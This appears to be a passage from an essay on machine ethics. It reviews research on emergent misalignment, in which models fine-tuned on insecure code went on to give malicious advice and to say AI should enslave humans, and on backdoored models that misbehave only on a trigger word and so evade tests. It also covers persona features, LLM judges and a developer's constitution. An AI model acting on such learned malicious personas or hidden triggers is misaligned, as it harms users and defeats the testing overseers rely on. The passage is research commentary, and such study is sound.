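In the tests so far, researchers manipulated a concept and observed how the model's answers changed. More surprising evidence came from an experiment that wasn't about moral concepts. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extra training on 6,000 coding tasks. In every example, the assistant supplied code with a security hole and didn't mention it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested that a woman who was tired of her husband might have him killed, and it said that AI should enslave humans.

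The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model gave none. On a broader set of 48 questions, 6 per cent of the trained model's answers were misaligned. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code didn't produce it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class on security. They infer that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself.

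A programmer would find this alarming, because Parnas's information hiding is meant to prevent this kind of spillover. In a language model, nobody has separated the part that writes code from the part that gives advice about marriage.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found features in a model that correspond to bad characters, including one the researchers called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour. A little further training on harmless data, even on an unrelated subject, could also reverse the misalignment. OpenAI later reported in *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* that some other features weaken when a model becomes misaligned, and that reactivating them can realign it.

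Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such features to web pages, and the best matches were stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This helps explain the result, because a model has to learn what villains are like to predict what one in a novel will say next, and training on sabotaged code may make a villain a better guess for who is speaking.

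Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether the misaligned persona exists in a model before harmful training. He gave the original model identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and recorded the directions in which its activations differed. The directions for four unrelated subjects, including code, overlapped far more than expected by chance. Blocking them throughout harmful training reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4 per cent of answers.

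Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so he hadn't isolated something that controlled only general bad behaviour. In his own runs with code, the models that learned from the educational version gave at least as many bad answers (4.5 to 8.0 per cent) as those that learned from the insecure version (1.8 to 5.2 per cent). This is some evidence against the view that apparent intention explains everything, though he used one fairly small model.

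### One dial or several?

If language models had a single representation of good and bad, and training on bad code shifted it towards bad, then lying, prejudice and flattery should all get worse together. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained each of eight models on 13 different harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. A score of 0 means that the training did not change the behaviour, and 1 means that the behaviour became as common as it could be.

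| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Discrimination | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.698 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.333 | 0.127 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

In Gemma-4-31B, deception rose and almost nothing else did. Deception was already common before the training, so its score of 0.425 corresponds to a rise of very roughly 13 to 23 percentage points. This result may be partly an artifact of the method, because the training technique reached only part of the model's unusual architecture. Even so, the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single factor controls all these behaviours. They are connected, but how strongly depends on the model and the data.

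The standard eight questions do not detect most of this. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of trained models with identical scores on them, and in 68 per cent of the pairs at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. On average, the models they trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions but had become more discriminatory.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on whether the phenomenon is robust. A few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but most of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. With the lengths equalised, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. The paper also finds only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

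A model that gives coherent harmful advice about marriage, money and medicine must have information that separates harmful advice from harmless advice in all three. I therefore think emergent misalignment is decent evidence that there was a fairly general moral concept to learn. It also proves that having the concept doesn't make a system behave well. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' definition of an explicitly ethical machine allowed for one that permits exactly what we forbid. That possibility seemed like a technicality before researchers trained a similar model.

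### Values written in prose

Developers can use a learned concept by naming it. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a long document in ordinary English that describes the character and values the company wants its model to have, and that it uses in training. In the document, Anthropic generally favours good judgement over strict rules. It chooses not to give "good" or "ethical" a technical definition, and says it means whatever those words normally mean.

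The constitution acknowledges that rules are more predictable than judgement, make violations easier to spot and are harder to talk a model out of. It keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions for cases where a mistake would be catastrophic, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Elsewhere it relies on the model's judgement, because rules can't cover every situation and they do harm when a model follows them rigidly.

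One of its arguments depends on narrow training having broad effects. Suppose a developer trains a model to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't serve the person. The model may also start acting like someone who cares more about protecting himself from blame than about the person he is talking to, even on other subjects. The research on insecure code makes this plausible, but those experiments used plainly harmful data, and I know of no comparable demonstration for an overcautious rule.

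Prose can handle some problems that formulas can't. The constitution doesn't have to set a number for how much trouble a nurse should take, or list every feature that could excuse her. People who have never studied probability can read it and object to it, which is harder to do with a threshold in a lender's code. But they can't tell from reading it how the model will apply it. With a fairness formula, we know what the program computes and argue about whether that is fairness, whereas a company that asks for fairness in plain English has asked for the right thing but still has to find out whether the model is fair.

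### What anyone can check

Developers mostly check a model's behaviour by running tests, which support much weaker claims than proofs. If a developer samples 3,000 conversations and finds no violation, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about one in a thousand. A service with ten million conversations a day could still have about 10,000 violations daily. The estimate also holds only for conversations like those in the sample. Betley and colleagues trained models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word. These models would have passed a test that didn't include the trigger.

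When there are thousands of answers to score, another language model usually does it. In the original experiments, GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100. Domingues and colleagues used two models from different families as judges and counted scores below 30 as misaligned. Nadaf noticed that his judge used only about ten different scores, so a rate based on that threshold mostly reflected how often the judge gave one particular score. Such studies use one model's learned moral concepts to measure another's. If both models learned the same prejudice from the same web pages, the judge will accept answers that express it.

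Examining a model's internals may eventually help, because a probe can take fewer resources than a behavioural test and may detect a change earlier. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that the toxic persona feature sometimes revealed misalignment before it appeared in the sampled answers. But *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) points out that training a model to be more honest, or otherwise trying to change one attribute, may change others too. Anyone who claims to have adjusted honesty has to specify what else was supposed to stay the same, and then check that it did.

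Suppose a bank replaces its small network, which reads 20 facts about each applicant, with a language model that reads a letter. Urban and colleagues' tool could prove that race makes no difference to the small network's decisions, at least in some region of its inputs. The bank can't state that condition precisely for the language model, because a letter has no separate entry for race that could be changed. The applicant's name, school and phrasing may all indicate race. The bank can change the names in a thousand letters and check whether the decisions change. This test is worth doing, but it doesn't prove anything about other letters.

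A lender can still set a hard limit outside the model, as Foster recommends for agents, so that any loan above a certain size needs a human signature whatever the model outputs. It can also compute selection rates and error rates for each group in the usual way, since those formulas use only the decisions and what happened afterwards.
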